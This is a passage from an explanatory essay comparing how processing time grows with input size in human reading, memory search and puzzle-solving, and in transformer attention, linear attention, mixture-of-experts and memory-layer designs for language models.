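Direct access saves time but may not reduce the total computation. If the brain compares a cue with every stored word at once, the number of comparisons still grows with the number of words in memory, as it does with the number of items in pop-out visual search.

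### How firm is the finding of constant speed?

The conclusion rests on failing to find a difference, which is informative only if the experiment could have found one. *Statistical Power in Response Signal Paradigm Experiments* (Logačev and Bozkurt, 2021) simulated thousands of such experiments with known differences built in. With 10 to 50 participants, the method usually detected a gap in final accuracy of more than 0.6 d′. It often missed differences in δ of up to 150 milliseconds, and it did worst in the version Johns and colleagues used, where people respond several times per sentence. *Statistical properties of the speed-accuracy trade-off (SAT) paradigm in sentence processing* (Pankratz, Yadav and colleagues, 2021) also simulated data with known effects, and its statistical model recovered the effect on accuracy but not the effects on speed.

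A search at 10 milliseconds per word would add 40 milliseconds when the gap grows from four words to eight, which could easily go undetected in an experiment with five students. A search at 50 milliseconds per word, the pace at which attention moves through a visual display, would add 200 milliseconds and be much harder to miss.

Studies of ordinary reading do find that people slow down when related words are further apart. Grodner and Gibson (2005), in *Consequences of the Serial Nature of Linguistic Input for Sentenial Complexity*, start from the idea that more distant material is harder to reactivate. *Dependency Resolution Difficulty Increases with Distance in Persian Separable Complex Predicates* reports that Persian readers took longer over a verb when the word it belonged with was further away, even when the verb was easy to predict. Their reading time was about half a second, and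 the slowdown was 5 per cent or more of that. But Bartek, Lewis and colleagues (2011) noted that the evidence for such effects came almost entirely from one reading task and one class of complex sentences.

The two sets of results can both be right. Suppose every attempt to retrieve a word takes 250 milliseconds, and readers try again when an attempt fails. If 90 per cent of attempts succeed, retrieval takes an average of 250/0.9, or 278 milliseconds. If 77 per cent succeed, it takes 325 milliseconds. So if attempts fail more often as distance grows, average reading time rises even though each attempt takes the same time.

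Even if distance does slow people down, the time to understand a whole text still grows linearly with its length, because the delay per word is limited. Few sentences separate a subject from its verb by more than a dozen words, and the distance doesn't carry over into the next sentence.

### Reading time and predictability

The time a word takes depends strongly on how predictable it is. Shain, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*, analysed six sets of English reading data with over 2.2 million data points. In some, cameras tracked readers' eyes; in others, readers pressed a key to bring up each word. The researchers used language models to estimate the probability p of each word given the words before it, and compared several formulas for turning p into reading time. The best overall was

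time = a + b × log(1/p).

The quantity log(1/p) is the word's surprisal. With base-2 logarithms, each halving of the probability adds b milliseconds. If b is 4, a word with probability 1/2 takes 4 milliseconds more than a, a one-in-a-thousand word about 40 more, and a one-in-a-million word about 80 more.

In the data, readers took clearly longer on words with a probability of 0.0001 than on words with a probability of 0.001. This is evidence against a rival account, in which readers prepare for likely words in advance and save time in proportion to the word's probability. If so, the two kinds of word would take almost the same time, since readers would prepare for neither. Shain and colleagues take this as support for the view that understanding means revising the probabilities of many possible interpretations at once, with larger revisions taking more time.

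The exact shape of the curve is less certain than its advantage over the rival account. A curve somewhat steeper than logarithmic fitted better in one large dataset and when the probabilities came from bigger language models, but similar curves often fitted almost as well.

A choice among N equally likely words gives each a probability of 1/N, so on this formula reading time grows with log N. This is a real case of sub-linear growth, but in the number of alternatives for one word. It doesn't make reading sub-linear in the length of the text. Adding up the formula over n words gives

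total time = a × n + b × log(1/P),

where P is the probability of the whole text, because the probabilities of successive words multiply. If the words carry h bits of surprisal on average, the total is (a + b × h) × n, which is linear. Context makes later words somewhat easier to guess, so h may fall over the first pages. It can't reach zero while the text still contains anything new.

### Grouping words into phrases

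*The Now-or-Never Bottleneck* (Christiansen and Chater, 2016) offers a general reason why time per word might stay constant. Memory for raw sound fades or is overwritten within moments, so the brain has to recode speech at once. It groups sounds into words, words into phrases, and phrases into larger units of meaning, and passes each group to the next level before another arrives.

In a simplified version of such a scheme, every three units at one level become one unit at the next. A text of n words needs n/3 groupings at the first level, n/9 at the second and so on, which adds up to less than n/2, so the total work is linear. The listener holds no more than three units at each level, and 100,000 words need only about 11 levels. However, the listener keeps older material only in summary.

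If people process language in phrases, their predictions should reflect those phrases. *Constituent-constrained word prediction during language comprehension*, published in *Nature Neuroscience* on 21 April 2026, tested this by measuring brain activity and behaviour. According to ESI (2026), the Frankfurt neuroscience institute where some of the researchers work, people predicted words more accurately within a phrase than across a phrase boundary. The researchers explain that the brain trades some accuracy for a lower load on working memory. Vetchinnikova and Zolotilin, in *Does perceptual chunking facilitate predictive processing in spontaneous speech?*, similarly propose that listeners predict from the current short chunk of speech because they can't use the full context.

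Some earlier studies found that features of a word match brain activity before the word begins, and took this as a sign of prediction. Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026) showed in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* that regularities in the speech itself can produce this match without any prediction. The behavioural results in the *Nature Neuroscience* study do not have this particular weakness.

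### Parsing with a grammar

Parsing is working out a sentence's structure. The number of possible structures grows very fast with the sentence's length. There are 4,862 ways to divide a string of 10 words into nested pairs, and nearly 1.8 billion for 20 words, though a grammar rules most of them out.

A standard method, the CKY algorithm, avoids listing them all. It first labels each word with its possible roles, such as noun or verb. It then takes every pair of neighbouring words and records what phrases they could form, then every run of three words, and so on up to the whole sentence. For each run, the algorithm tries every point at which it could split into two shorter runs, whose labels are already in the table. The number of combinations of run and split point is

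(n³ − n)/6,

or 165 for 10 words and 1,330 for 20. Doubling the length multiplies the work by about eight, so the time is cubic in the number of words. The size of the grammar multiplies it further.

The n in cubic time is the length of one sentence, so for sentences of similar length, the time to parse a text grows in proportion to the number of sentences. A book of 5,000 sentences with 20 words each needs 5,000 × 1,330, or about 6.7 million combinations, and a book twice as long needs twice as many. Parsing the same 100,000 words as a single sentence would need about 170 trillion. Dividing text into sentences therefore avoids much of the computation that a cleverer algorithm might otherwise have to avoid.

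People do not seem to build the whole table. Consider "While Susan was dressing the baby played on the floor." Most readers first assume Susan is dressing the baby and have to revise that reading when they reach "played". The CKY algorithm would have recorded both readings. Following only one reading, or a small fixed number, takes linear time but sometimes leads to errors.

Nested clauses show a harsher limit. "The rat the cat chased ran away" is easy to understand. "The rat the cat the dog bit chased ran away" applies the same rule once more, and most people can't follow it, although CKY needs only 165 combinations for its ten words. Readers may not even notice when such a sentence lacks a verb. *Memory Limitations and Structural Forgetting* (Gibson and Thomas, 1999) found that people rated these incomplete doubly nested sentences no worse than complete ones. For example, "The letter that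 the clerk who the manager had hired was late" can seem grammatical, though "the clerk" has no verb.

Lewis, Vasishth and Van Dyke (2006) attribute both the strengths and the severe limits of human sentence processing to general principles of memory. Direct access to a stored word is fast when the cue fits that word much better than the rest. But in a doubly nested sentence, several nouns still lack their verbs, and the cues fit more than one of them.

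### The cost of attention in a transformer

To compare tokens, a transformer layer computes three lists of numbers for each one: a query q, a key k and a value v. It multiplies a new token's query with the key of each earlier token, number by number, and adds up the products to get a score. It turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

weight of token j = exp(q · k<sub>j</sub>) / sum of exp(q · k<sub>i</sub>) over all tokens i so far.

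The output is the average of the values with these weights. This is also a content-addressable memory, because the query finds matching tokens wherever they are in the text.

A sequence of n tokens requires n(n + 1)/2 comparisons, including each token's comparison with itself. That is 500,500 comparisons for 1,000 tokens and about 5 billion for 100,000. Every layer repeats these comparisons, usually several times with different queries and keys.

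This growth is hard to see in short texts, because each token also passes through other parts of the layer that do a fixed amount of work per token. If a token's list holds d numbers, a typical layer uses about 24d² arithmetic operations per token on the fixed part and about 4td on attention to t tokens. The two are equal when t is 6d, which is around 25,000 tokens if d is 4,096. Below that length, the fixed part takes up most of the time per token, so total work looks roughly linear.

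The model also has to keep the earlier keys and values in memory. A model with 32 layers that stores a full key and value for each token, at two bytes per number, needs about half a megabyte per token, or 52 gigabytes for 100,000 tokens. Designers have found ways to reduce the memory needed, but it still grows with the length of the text.

### Cheaper replacements for attention

A recurrent network instead keeps a state of fixed size, updates it with each new token and then discards the token. Each token takes constant time, so the total time grows linearly with the length of the text. Mamba, a 2023 design, works this way.

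Linear attention reaches the same result from the side of the transformer. If we drop the exponential from the weights, and the division that makes them add up to one, the output for a query q is the sum of (q · k<sub>j</sub>) × v<sub>j</sub> over the earlier tokens. We can then rearrange it:

sum of (q · k<sub>j</sub>) × v<sub>j</sub> = q · (sum of k<sub>j</sub> × v<sub>j</sub>),

where k<sub>j</sub> × v<sub>j</sub> stands for the table of all products between a number in the key and a number in the value. The sum on the right doesn't depend on the query. The model can keep it as a running total, add one table per token and never look at the old tokens again. The exponential in ordinary attention blocks this shortcut.

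A state of fixed size can't hold an exact copy of a text of unlimited length. Each token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16.6 bits to store, so a state of a million bits can hold at most about 60,000 arbitrary tokens. Ordinary prose compresses better than random tokens, so the state can hold more of it, but there is still a limit.

Several designs from 2025 try to keep more of the text while using fewer computing resources. In *Log-Linear Attention*, Guo, Yang and colleagues replaced the single running total with a set of summaries whose number grows with the logarithm of the text's length. Summaries of recent text cover a few tokens each, while those of older text cover thousands. This resembles the scheme of nested phrases, except that the boundaries fall at fixed positions regardless of what the text contains.

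Sparse attention keeps every token but uses only some of them at each step. In DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp model, a small component scores all the earlier tokens with little compute, and the main attention then uses only the 2,048 with the highest scores. The compute for scoring still grows quadratically with the length of the text. Hybrid designs mix different kinds of layers. Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear has three layers of linear attention for each layer of full attention, which cuts the number of comparisons to a quarter, but that number still grows quadratically.

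| Design | Average cost per layer for 100,000 tokens | Growth of total work | What remains of old tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 5 billion comparisons | Quadratic | Everything |
| Sparse (2,048 selected) | 200 million comparisons, 5 billion cheap scores | Quadratic, small constant | Everything, mostly unread |
| Hybrid (one full layer in four) | 1.25 billion comparisons, plus updates | Quadratic, smaller constant | Everything, in the full layers |
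| Log-linear attention | At most 1.7 million summary readings | n × log n | Summaries, coarser with age |
| Linear attention or recurrent | 100,000 updates | Linear | One summary of fixed size |

In common designs, reading or updating a summary takes roughly as much computation as a hundred comparisons, so the savings are smaller than they appear from the raw counts, though still large at this length.

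### A task that no fast method can do

Alman and Yu (2024) proved in *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers* that some of the loss is unavoidable. Their task is to find the two most similar, or two least similar, documents among n. Each document becomes a list of ones and zeros recording which key words it contains. The similarity of two documents is the number of key words they share, divided by the square root of the product of their key-word counts.

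Comparing every pair takes quadratic time. Alman and Yu showed that, if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, no algorithm can find the most similar pair on all inputs in time proportional to n<sup>1.99</sup> or any other fixed power below 2. The same limit applies to finding a pair that is only roughly the most similar. The hypothesis is unproven but widely used. It concerns puzzles in which each of v switches must be on or off and every rule mentions only a few switches. Under the hypothesis, no method stays substantially faster than trying all 2<sup>v</sup> settings as the rules are allowed to mention more switches.

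A standard construction turns such a puzzle into a problem of comparing documents. It splits the switches into two halves and lists every setting of each half, which gives 2<sup>v/2</sup> settings per list. Each setting becomes a document whose key words are the rules it leaves unsatisfied. Two settings, one from each list, solve the puzzle exactly when every rule is satisfied by at least one of them, which means their documents share no key words. With n = 2<sup>v/2</sup> documents per list, checking all pairs takes n² = 2<sup>v</sup> comparisons. A method that found the least similar pair in time n<sup>1.9</sup> would solve the puzzle in time 2<sup>0.95v</sup>, which the hypothesis rules out.

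Alman and Yu also proved that a single attention unit, with simple processing before and after it, can detect whether any pair of documents is more similar than a given threshold. A recurrent model that reads the documents once in linear time cannot do this for every large collection, however well trained it is.

The proof applies to brains as well as chips, because a fixed number of neurons can do only a limited amount of work per second. Someone who reads n abstracts once, taking constant time for each, does linear work and is not guaranteed to find the closest pair. In practice, people would sort the abstracts by topic and compare within each pile, which is a heuristic. If the hypothesis is true, the brain has no undiscovered algorithm that does this task exactly in linear time.

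The result applies to the worst case and to long inputs, so it has little bearing on ordinary reading, which rarely requires comparing every part of a text with every other part. A design that uses less computation may do well on most real documents.

### Do people stay fast by forgetting the wording?

The machine designs suggest that time per word stays constant in people because they discard most of the exact text. *Less is More* argues more generally that tight limits on neural capacity force the brain to compress information and suppress what is irrelevant.

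People quickly forget the exact wording of what they hear. Sachs (1967), in *Recognition Memory for Syntactic and Semantic Aspects of Connected Discourse*, interrupted recorded passages and asked listeners whether a test sentence was identical to one they had heard. When the original sentence had just played, they noticed changes to both wording and meaning. After another 80 syllables, about half a minute of speech, they could hardly detect rewording that kept the meaning, but they still caught most changes in meaning.

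The reading data hint, less directly, that people may retain less detail from a text than a large language model uses. In the study by Shain and colleagues, the small language model GPT-2 predicted human reading times better than GPT-3, which has over a thousand times more parameters and is better at predicting text. However, Shain and colleagues suggested that GPT-3's training data may have included the test passages, which would distort its estimates.

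However, the students in the experiment by Johns and colleagues retrieved a noun from eight words back apparently as fast as one from four words back, and when they succeeded, the noun was still in memory. Simultaneous comparison explains this better than forgetting does. Over a longer stretch, the two may work together, because forgetting limits how many stored items a cue has to reach.

People forget exact wording, but this doesn't prove that forgetting makes comprehension fast. The brain could keep pace with speech for some other reason and forget the words anyway. A stronger test would ask people to retain the exact wording and measure whether their time per word then rises with the length of the text. Everyday experience suggests that it would, since an actor can read a part in an hour but needs days to learn it by heart. Readers who need the exact terms of a contract usually look them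 up instead of memorising them, and the search takes longer in a longer contract unless it has an index.

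## Searching memory: human recall and machine look-up

Human recall, at least on a large scale, is much faster than an item-by-item search would be. Let n now be the number of items in a person's memory that could be the answer. An adult who knows 40,000 words can name a familiar object in about a second. In the best-known experiments on memory search, each item adds about 38 milliseconds, and at that rate searching 40,000 words would take about 25 minutes. Naming time must therefore grow far more slowly with n than search time does in those experiments.

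This calculation is better evidence for sub-linear time in humans than anything in vision or reading. Like the flat times in pop-out search, it doesn't show how much total work is done. Experiments that vary n directly have found times that grow linearly, grow logarithmically or stay flat, partly because n stands for different things in different experiments.

### From short lists to long ones

Sternberg (1966), in *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, showed eight students a list of one to six digits, then a test digit, and timed how long they took to decide whether it was on the list. The averages fell almost exactly on a straight line:

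response time = 397 + 38 × n milliseconds.

Later experiments of the same kind agree closely. *A common short-term memory retrieval rate may describe many cognitive procedures* puts their average at 37 milliseconds per item.

If the students had stopped at a match, the line for "yes" answers would have had half the slope of the line for "no" answers, roughly as in the visual search for a digital 2. For lists of two to six digits, the two slopes were nearly equal, so Sternberg concluded that the scan runs to the end of the list even after a match. This could save time if checking for a match is slow. Suppose a comparison takes 38 milliseconds and a check takes 100. For six digits, six comparisons and one check at the end take 328 milliseconds, while checking after every comparison and stopping at the match takes 483 on average.

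Sternberg also considered whether people might compare all the digits at once and respond when the slowest comparison ends, as in the account of logarithmic visual search. If the comparison times are independent, each extra digit can add only a limited amount of time, and the measured increase exceeded that limit. A logarithmic curve also fitted the data significantly worse than the line. These results don't exclude parallel comparisons that share a limited resource and slow one another down.

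Burrows and Okada (1975), in *Memory retrieval from long and short lists*, tested longer lists of up to 20 items. They found that two straight lines described the response times well, with the slope changing at about the number of items people can hold in mind at once. The choice between these lines and the alternative, a single logarithmic curve, matters a great deal for large n, because time on the second line would still grow linearly.

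Wolfe (2012) tested longer lists in *Saved by a Log*. People memorised between 1 and 100 pictures, then searched displays of up to 16 objects for any of them. Response time rose linearly with the number of objects on the display but logarithmically with the number in memory. Wolfe used the results for 1 to 16 memorised pictures to accurately predict the response times of different people who had memorised 100. Linear and logarithmic predictions are far apart at 100 items, so this is a stricter test than fitting a curve to a short list.

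Wolfe's example is a search for any of 1,000 Facebook friends in a crowd of 100. Comparing every friend with every face at 25 milliseconds per comparison would take 2,500 seconds (about 42 minutes). If each doubling of the number of friends instead added 25 milliseconds per face, each face would take about 250 milliseconds and the whole crowd about 25 seconds. *Examining the effects of passive and active strategies on behavior during hybrid visual memory search* notes that the logarithmic pattern also holds when people look for categories of objects instead of particular pictures.

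Brain recordings also support this. In *Logarithmical changes in neural latency with increasing list lengths in visual memory*, 60 people studied lists of up to 128 objects. The delay in the electrical signals that distinguish old objects from new ones grew with the logarithm of list length. At least some of the extra time therefore seems to come from memory itself, before the hand moves.

### Does the logarithm come from a search?

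A logarithmic curve can come from binary search, in which each step rules out half of the remaining items, but it can also have other causes. In *An Exemplar-Familiarity Model Predicts Short-Term and Long-Term Probe Recognition*, Nosofsky, Cox and colleagues (2014) pointed out that Wolfe's participants studied different sets for different lengths of time, and that items in small sets were tested more often. Both differences could have affected how strongly participants remembered each picture.

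They removed these differences in a test of 150 students, who saw 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 pictures for a second each and then judged whether a test picture had been among them. Response times again rose along a flattening curve, although errors rose too. For pictures that had been on the list, response time depended almost entirely on how far back they had appeared, and the length of the list made little further difference.

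Recency alone could produce a logarithmic curve. Suppose the time to recognise a picture rises with ln k, where k is how many places from the end of the list it appeared. If the test picture is equally likely to come from any position, the average is

(ln 1 + ln 2 + … + ln n)/n,

which is close to ln n − 1 for large n. Response time would grow with the logarithm of list length even though nobody searched the list. This can't directly explain why people were also slower to reject new pictures on longer lists, since a new picture has no position. In the model that Nosofsky and colleagues propose, a test picture retrieves all the stored pictures at once, the similar and recent ones most strongly, and their combined familiarity drives the decision.

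One group of students had an easier task because every list was drawn from the same 16 pictures and the wrong answers always came from another 16. The time they took to reject a new picture did not change with list length, presumably because they had learned which pictures belonged to which set and no longer needed the current list. So response times for the same 16 pictures can rise with list length or stay flat, depending on whether people can reuse what they learned earlier.

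### Choosing among responses

Hick's law describes how long people take to choose a response, such as which key to press when a particular light comes on. With n equally likely options, the usual formula is

time = a + b × log<sub>2</sub>(n + 1).

Going from one option to three adds b milliseconds, and so does going from three to seven. *Information Theory and Cognition* traces the law to experiments that Merkel published in 1885, in which people rested their fingers on ten keys and lifted the finger that matched a numeral. In 1952, Hick analysed Merkel's data along with new data. He added 1 to n, the number of options, to count "no signal yet" as another possibility.

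When there are more options, each one appears less often. Van 't Wout (2017), in *The contribution of stimulus frequency and recency to set-size effects*, separated the effect of the number of options from the effects of frequency and recency. In the study, 24 people pressed keys for colours or shapes, with four options in one half of the session and six in the other. The two extra options added 150 milliseconds to response times for ordinary items, but only 52 for items that appeared equally often and equally recently in both halves. About two-thirds of the effect therefore came from how often and how recently people had used each response. That 52-millisecond increase shrank to 27 by the last third of each half.

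Researchers disagree about whether practice can remove the rest. According to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, well-trained people take the same time however many options there are. But van ‘t Wout cites two older experiments in which a sizeable effect remained after 5,000 and 15,000 trials. The law also fails for some responses that need little or no training. *Effect of uncertainty on the time course for selection of verbal name codes* (Berryhill, Kveraga and colleagues, 2005) reports earlier findings that eye movements towards a target start equally fast however many places it might appear in.

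*Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* lists choice tasks in which response time is constant, logarithmic, linear or exponential in the number of options, so Hick's law only weakly supports a general claim about thought. The law also concerns just the few options relevant at the moment. Someone choosing among ten keys knows thousands of other responses, and these don't seem to interfere.

### The fan effect and the expert

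Knowing more can slow recall. *Retrieval of Information from Long-Term Memory* (Anderson, 1983) reviews experiments on this slowing, called the fan effect, which Anderson first reported in 1974. People memorised 26 sentences such as "A lawyer is in the park", with one to three facts about each person and each place. They then had to recognise the sentences among new combinations of the same words. They took 1.169 seconds on average when they knew one fact about the place, 1.248 seconds when they knew three, and 1.357 seconds when they knew three about both the person and the place.

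In Anderson's explanation, memory is a network. Reading "lawyer" activates that concept, and the activation spreads along its links to the facts about lawyers. A concept can send out only a limited amount of activation, so with N equally strong links, each carries 1/N of the total. If recognition had to wait for one such link to deliver a fixed amount, the wait would be proportional to N. Under this theory, recognition time could therefore grow linearly even though activation spreads along all the links in parallel.

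The effect extends to facts people have known for years. In one experiment, people learned invented facts about famous figures, such as "Napoleon was from India." The more invented facts they learned about someone, the longer they took to confirm true facts about that person.

Experts aren't the slowest people to answer questions about their own subject, although the fan effect implies they should be. Anderson found that people took 2.16 seconds to confirm that Ted Kennedy was a senator and 2.50 seconds for Birch Bayh, about whom they knew less. Practice explains part of this. In another experiment, people practised each memorised sentence 600 times over five weeks. They were slower at first on sentences that shared words with others, but the curves fitted to both kinds levelled off at 0.36 seconds, so enough practice would remove the fan effect.

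Experts can also avoid retrieving the exact fact. *Experience Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Reder, Paynter and colleagues, 2007) describes experiments in which people learned several facts about a character, all on one theme, such as a train journey. When the false test sentences were on unrelated subjects, knowing more facts did not slow people down, because they could accept any sentence that fitted the theme. When the false sentences were on the same theme, people had to find the exact fact, and the fan effect returned. When asked only whether a sentence was consistent with the story, people who knew more relevant facts answered faster.

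Anderson adds that a second theme slowed people down, but the number of facts within that irrelevant theme did not. This resembles using an index: if someone knows 100 facts about a subject, grouped into 10 themes of 10 facts each, they can choose among the 10 themes and then among 10 facts, instead of searching all 100. The experts' speed therefore has at least three plausible sources (practice, inference and organisation), none of which requires an unknown kind of algorithm.

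### Indexes, hashes and partial cues

Computers have faster indexes than a sorted list. A hash table uses a fixed formula, the hash function, to turn an item into the number of a storage slot. To store a million phone numbers, a program might scramble the digits of each into a number between 1 and 2,000,000 and put the entry in that slot. To find an entry, it repeats the calculation and goes straight to the slot. Two entries sometimes land in the same slot (a collision), but with twice as many slots as entries, a search examines fewer than two entries on average. The average search time does not grow with n as long as the table grows in proportion.

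An ordinary hash needs the exact item, because changing one digit sends the search somewhere else. Human memory has to work with inexact cues, such as a familiar face in bad light. Locality-sensitive hashing is designed for this. It describes each item by a list of numbers, which we can picture as an arrow pointing in some direction, and divides the space with a random flat surface through the centre. Each item gets a 1 or a 0 according to its side of the surface. Two arrows at an angle of θ degrees get the same bit with probability

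1 − θ/180.

Ten such surfaces give a ten-bit slot number, and so 1,024 slots. Two similar items 18 degrees apart agree on each bit with probability 0.9 and on all ten with probability 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.35. With ten separate tables, each using its own surfaces, the two similar items share a slot in at least one table about 98.6 per cent of the time. Two unrelated items at right angles share a slot in a given table with probability 1/1,024. A search among a million unrelated items therefore examines about 10,000 of them, or 1 per cent, and misses about one similar item in 70. With the best choice of bits and tables for each n, the work in this example grows roughly as n<sup>0.15</sup>.

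Dasgupta, Stevens and Navlakha (2017), in *A Neural Algorithm for a Fundamental Computing Problem*, argued that the fruit fly's smell circuit is a hash of this kind. A smell reaches the circuit as about 50 numbers, one for each type of receptor. These feed about 2,000 neurons called Kenyon cells, each of which sums about six of them, chosen roughly at random. An inhibitory neuron then silences all but the most active 5 per cent. The 100 cells still active form the smell's tag. Similar smells share many of these cells, while two random tags would share about five.

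When the researchers tried the same scheme on standard collections of images and word data, it found similar items more accurately than ordinary locality-sensitive hashing with tags of comparable size. Computing a tag takes about 12,000 additions however many smells the fly has learned, so in this case both total work and time stay constant as n grows. But the more smells a fly learns, the more their tags overlap, and the more easily it can confuse them.

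A content-addressable memory retrieves a whole item from part of it. John Hopfield's 1982 network is the classic example. Each unit is either +1 or −1, and a stored pattern is one setting of all the units. The weight between two units is the sum, over all stored patterns, of the product of their values. To recall a pattern, we set the units to a damaged copy. Each unit then multiplies every other unit's value by the weight between them, adds up the results, and takes the sign of the sum as its new value. After a few rounds, the network usually settles into the nearest stored pattern.

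A Hopfield network with 1,000 units can hold about 138 random patterns before recall breaks down. When it recalls a pattern from a damaged copy, each round of updates takes about a million multiplications. Comparing the copy with all 138 patterns directly would take only 138,000. The network does more total work than this scan, but gains speed by running all its units at once. It can also settle into a blend of several stored patterns instead of recalling one of them.

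Lynch, Musco and Parter (2017) studied look-up by address in *Neuro-RAM Unit with Applications to Similarity Testing and Compression in Spiking Neural Networks*. Suppose n neurons each hold one bit, and a few others give the position of the bit to read. Their circuit reads it in about t steps with about n/t extra neurons, for any t up to the square root of n. Ignoring constant factors, it could read one bit out of a million in about 100 steps with roughly 10,000 extra neurons. They proved that no such circuit can do much better, so faster reading needs more neurons. The design shows that look-up fits within the hundred-step rule, though nobody has found this circuit in a brain.

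### Mixture-of-experts models

Language models can also use only part of what they have learned for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers contain many small networks, called experts, instead of one large one. A router scores all the experts for each token, and only the highest-scoring ones run. The parameters used for a token are called the active parameters.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, has about 1 trillion parameters, of which about 32 billion, or 3 per cent, are active for each token. In nearly every layer, a router picks eight of 384 experts, and one additional expert always runs. The router still compares the token with all 384, so its work grows linearly with the number of experts. But this takes under 3 million multiplications per layer, while running the nine experts takes about 400 million. Adding experts therefore increases what the model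 can store while barely changing the work per token.

Training takes less computation in the same way, since it needs about six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token. Moonshot trained Kimi K2, which K2.5 builds on, on 15.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Using all the parameters for every token would have taken about 30 times as many.

Memory use does not fall, because the next token may need any expert. Even at half a byte per parameter, a trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes. They are usually spread over several chips, which must exchange data at every layer. Training can also go wrong if the router happens to send more tokens to a few experts early on. Those experts get more training, improve and receive still more tokens, while the rest learn little. Designers counteract this by adjusting the router's scores or penalising uneven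 use, which sometimes sends a token to an expert that suits it less well.

### Memory layers

A memory layer has a very large number of slots, each with a key and a value, and each token's query reads only the few slots whose keys match it best. Comparing the query with a million keys to find those slots would cancel the saving in computation. Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2019) solved this problem in *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* by building each key from two halves.

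Combining 1,000 possible first halves with 1,000 possible second halves gives 1,000,000 keys. The layer also splits the query in two and compares each half with its own set of 1,000, which makes 2,000 comparisons. It keeps the 32 best matches from each set. These form 32 × 32, or 1,024, combinations, and the layer scores each one by adding the scores of its two halves. It then reads the 32 best slots and averages their values, giving better matches more weight.

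The shortcut always finds the 32 best keys. If a key's first half is not among the 32 best first halves, then joining each of those 32 to the key's own second half gives 32 keys with higher totals, so the original key can't be in the top 32. The same argument applies to second halves.

Comparing half a key takes half as much work as comparing a full one, so the search does about a thousandth of the work of a full scan. The search's work grows with the square root of the number of slots.

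| Method | Work for n = 1,000,000 | Work for n = 4,000,000 | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full scan | 1,000,000 comparisons | 4,000,000 comparisons | Slow |
| Binary search | At most 20 comparisons | At most 22 comparisons | Needs an exact cue |
| Hash table | Under 2 entries on average | Under 2 entries on average | Needs an exact cue |
| Ten similarity hashes of ten bits | About 10,000 candidates | About 40,000 candidates | Misses some similar items |
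| Product keys | 2,000 half-keys, 1,024 sums | 4,000 half-keys, 1,024 sums | Keys can't be arbitrary |

The last limitation is that the keys can't be set independently. The million keys are built from 2,000 shared halves, so when training changes the first half of one key, it also changes the 999 other keys that share that half. The scheme works because training adapts the queries and values to this grid of keys. It would not speed up a search through a million keys that someone else had chosen.

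Lample and colleagues found that a 12-layer transformer with a memory layer predicted text better than a 24-layer one without it, and ran twice as fast. In *Memory Layers at Scale* (2024), researchers at Meta expanded such layers to 128 billion parameters and found the largest gains on factual questions. DeepSeek's Engram design, published in January 2026, instead hashes each run of two or three tokens into slot numbers and reads those slots directly, so the look-up time doesn't depend on the size of the table.

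Each of these designs can retrieve the wrong thing. Different phrases can collide in Engram's table, so it uses several hash functions and a filter that checks each result against the context. Product keys find the best matches to the query exactly, but the query is learned and may point to the wrong fact. Rarely used slots are especially unreliable because a slot is trained only on the tokens that select it.

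Ordinary language models have a related weakness. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues found that GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. In Anderson's network, activation can flow either way along a link. The models' stored facts seemed to work mainly in the direction in which the training text presented them, much as a phone book sorted by name is little help in finding who has a particular number.

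## Human performance on NP-hard puzzles

People can draw a short round trip through 20 cities in under a minute, although there are about 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> possible trips. The time they take grows linearly with the number of cities, but their trips are usually a few per cent to about 11 per cent longer than the shortest one. Finding the shortest trip is the travelling salesman problem, which is NP-hard. Ordinary programs can solve it for 20 cities in about a second. If people could solve it quickly and reliably for any number of cities, the brain would have an algorithm that computer scientists lack.

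### What NP-hard means

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below a constant times some fixed power of n, such as n³. When n goes from 20 to 40, n³ rises from 8,000 to 64,000, while 2<sup>n</sup> rises from about a million to about a trillion.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. "Is there a round trip of at most 500 kilometres?" is in NP because a computer can easily add up the distances on a proposed trip. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would also give one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method. Most computer scientists believe none exists, but nobody has proved it.

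NP-hardness concerns how the time needed to solve every possible input exactly grows with the input size, n. A single map of 20 cities has a fixed n, so it can't show that growth. *10 quick takes about AGI*, an online essay, adds that a solver may be able to exploit some regularity in a particular case, accept an approximate answer or avoid the problem altogether.

There are (n − 1)!/2 possible tours of n cities, because the starting city doesn't matter and each tour has the same length in both directions. Ten cities allow 181,440 tours. A computer that measured a thousand tours a second would need three minutes to measure them all, and about two million years for 20 cities.

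However, a program can find the shortest tour without listing them all. Suppose a tour starts at A and visits B and C in some order before reaching D. Only the shortest route for this stretch can be part of the shortest tour, so the program can store that route and discard the others. Building up from small groups of cities to large ones takes about 45 million steps for 20 cities, which a computer can do in well under a second. The number of steps still grows exponentially, reaching about 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> for 40 cities.

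Concorde, a leading exact solver, has found the provably shortest tour through 85,900 cities, although its time could still grow exponentially on the worst maps. *Understanding Human-like Solutions in Combinatorial Optimization via Learning and Search* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Concorde first solves an easier problem in which a tour may use a fraction of a link between two cities. The answer may be invalid, for example two separate loops instead of one tour. Concorde then adds a rule that excludes the invalid answer and solves the problem again. If it still can't settle whether the tour uses some link, it splits the problem into one case with the link and one without. It drops any case that can only produce tours longer than one it has already found.

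### How well people find short tours, and how fast

In 1996, MacGregor and Ormerod tested 45 people on maps of 10 cities and 20 people on maps of 20. *A model of human performance on the travelling salesperson problem* (MacGregor, Ormerod and Chronicle, 2000) reports that their tours were on average 3.8 per cent longer than the shortest for 10 cities and 6.3 per cent for 20. The difficulty depended on the number of cities in the interior of the map, not on the total. If all the cities lie round the edge, the best tour follows the edge, however many there are.

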